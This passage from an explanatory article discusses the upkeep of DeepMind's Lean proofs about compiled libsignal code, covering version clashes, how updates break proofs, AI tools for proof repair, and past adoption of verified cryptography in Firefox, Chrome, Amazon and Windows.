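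Combining files from several Lean projects can be difficult. Early in its work on blockchain software, Runtime Verification found that it could not load all its tools and libraries into one project, because each required a different version of Lean. Two libraries also used the same name for different entries, so no file could import both. The firm fixed the name clash itself, and the libraries' maintainers agreed on a common Lean version after several rounds of discussion. Anyone who wanted to use DeepMind's definitions with LeanDY or CSLib could have the same problems, and would also need a licence that allows it.

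The proofs about particular instructions are the hardest to reuse because most of their content concerns where one compiled program keeps its data and what it does next. That also makes them hard to maintain. Some probably contain general facts about 64-bit arithmetic or memory that would be useful elsewhere.

### Keeping up with libsignal

DeepMind verified libsignal 0.105.4 and has not announced proofs for any later version. Said and colleagues list version 0.88.1. Unless Signal skipped numbers, it released at least 17 versions between the two.

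How much work a new version causes depends on what has changed. If DeepMind divided its proofs in the usual way, into a proof that the program follows a model and a proof that the model is secure, the consequences are roughly these:

| What changes | What someone has to repair |
|---|---|
| The compiler or its settings | Proofs that the instructions follow the model |
| The Rust code, but not the protocol | The same proofs, possibly with new arguments |
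| The protocol | The model and its security proofs as well, and perhaps the theorems |

Signal's addition of SPQR in 2025 was a change of the third kind. Most updates are smaller, but even a small one can affect a lot of machine code. If a bug fix adds four instructions to one function, the functions stored after it may all move by 16 bytes. On AArch64, an ordinary call instruction contains the distance to the function it calls, so every call that crosses the added instructions changes too, even if the Rust code on either side is the same. This breaks proofs that mention exact addresses but not those that work for any address, so the work an update requires depends heavily on how the agents wrote the proofs.

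De Moura had seen proofs break this way long before Signal Shot. He created Z3, a program that searches for proofs automatically and that helped Microsoft find thousands of bugs. But the Lean FRO says that when people used Z3 to verify whole programs, minor edits to the code could break the proofs. He started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof search with proofs that people guide.

A source-level proof can limit how much must be redone when the compiler changes. seL4, a small operating system kernel, has Isabelle proofs that extend to its binary code. Its developers proved properties of the C source code and then used a largely automatic method to show that the compiled program matches it, so a new compiler affects only the second step. DeepMind's agents worked directly on the compiled file, so there is no source-level proof to reuse.

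### Repairs without DeepMind's agents

DeepMind did not release AlphaProof Code, so outsiders would have to repair the proofs with other tools, and several exist. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two from other companies, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, on proofs about cryptographic Rust code. The Beneficial AI Foundation has published a free set of instructions that AI agents can follow to write specifications and proofs, as Tegmark and his colleagues showed in April.

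The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude for this kind of repair work while verifying part of the programming language Move in Lean. The Lean FRO reports that Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases. Sergey had to find the new proof strategies himself. The project took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, but DeepMind's proofs are more than 160 times as long as the 39,000 lines it produced.

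Anthropic's work on 123 libraries is closer to DeepMind's because it also concerns compiled code. That work makes it plausible that a well-funded outside team could keep the Signal proofs up to date, but not certain, because proving security properties of separate libraries is a different task from connecting one library to the secrecy of a whole conversation. Nobody has published an attempt to repair any of DeepMind's theorems for a newer version of libsignal.

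Outsiders would have an advantage over DeepMind's original team when an update leaves the protocol unchanged, because they can keep the existing specifications. A reviewer can compare the old and new files to confirm that an agent repairing the proofs has not weakened a theorem. People would then have to read only the trusted lines that changed, rather than all 26,000. The computing cost could still be high.

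### Verified code in Firefox, Chrome and Windows

In the best-known earlier cases, companies adopted verified code and left most of the proof work to others. Researchers at Inria and Microsoft wrote the cryptographic library HACL* in F*, translated it automatically into C, and presented it in 2017. That November, Mozilla shipped the HACL* code for Curve25519, the elliptic curve behind Signal's Diffie-Hellman keys, in Firefox 57. Mozilla's engineers did not have to learn F*. They maintained a copy of the C code, which an automated test compared with the code HACL* generated, while the researchers maintained the proofs.

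Fiat Cryptography, a program from MIT, made upkeep easier still. It takes a prime number and generates C code for arithmetic modulo that prime, and its developers proved that the generated code is correct. An engineer can therefore support another prime by running the program again, without writing a new proof. By 2019, Google was using such code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome. Andres Erbsen, who led the work on Fiat Cryptography, later joined Google and set the test problem that the Lean FRO used to develop SymM.

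Amazon did something similar with Lean. One of its cloud services runs SampCert, a verified program that adds random noise to data so that nobody can identify individuals. SampCert's proofs are more than 12,000 lines long, according to the Lean FRO.

DeepMind's work cannot spread in this way because it contains no new code for a company to install. Signal's users already run the code that the theorems describe, apart from differences in how it was compiled. To adopt the proofs, Signal would have to rerun and repair them for each release, as it already does for SPQR.

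Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would verify new Rust code in SymCrypt, and test versions of Windows now use the verified code for ML-KEM and SHA-3. Microsoft publishes the proofs alongside the code. When an engineer changes the Rust, the tools can translate it into Lean again and rerun the proofs, and AI agents help repair any that fail. A failure means either that the proof needs updating or that the change has introduced a bug. Each function has a web page that lists what the team has proved and under which assumptions, so engineers who don't know Lean can object if the theorem is weaker than they expected.

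Microsoft controls both the code and the proofs, so the engineers whose changes break a proof work for the same company as the people who fix it. Signal maintains libsignal, but DeepMind wrote the proofs about it, and neither has said who will update the proofs.
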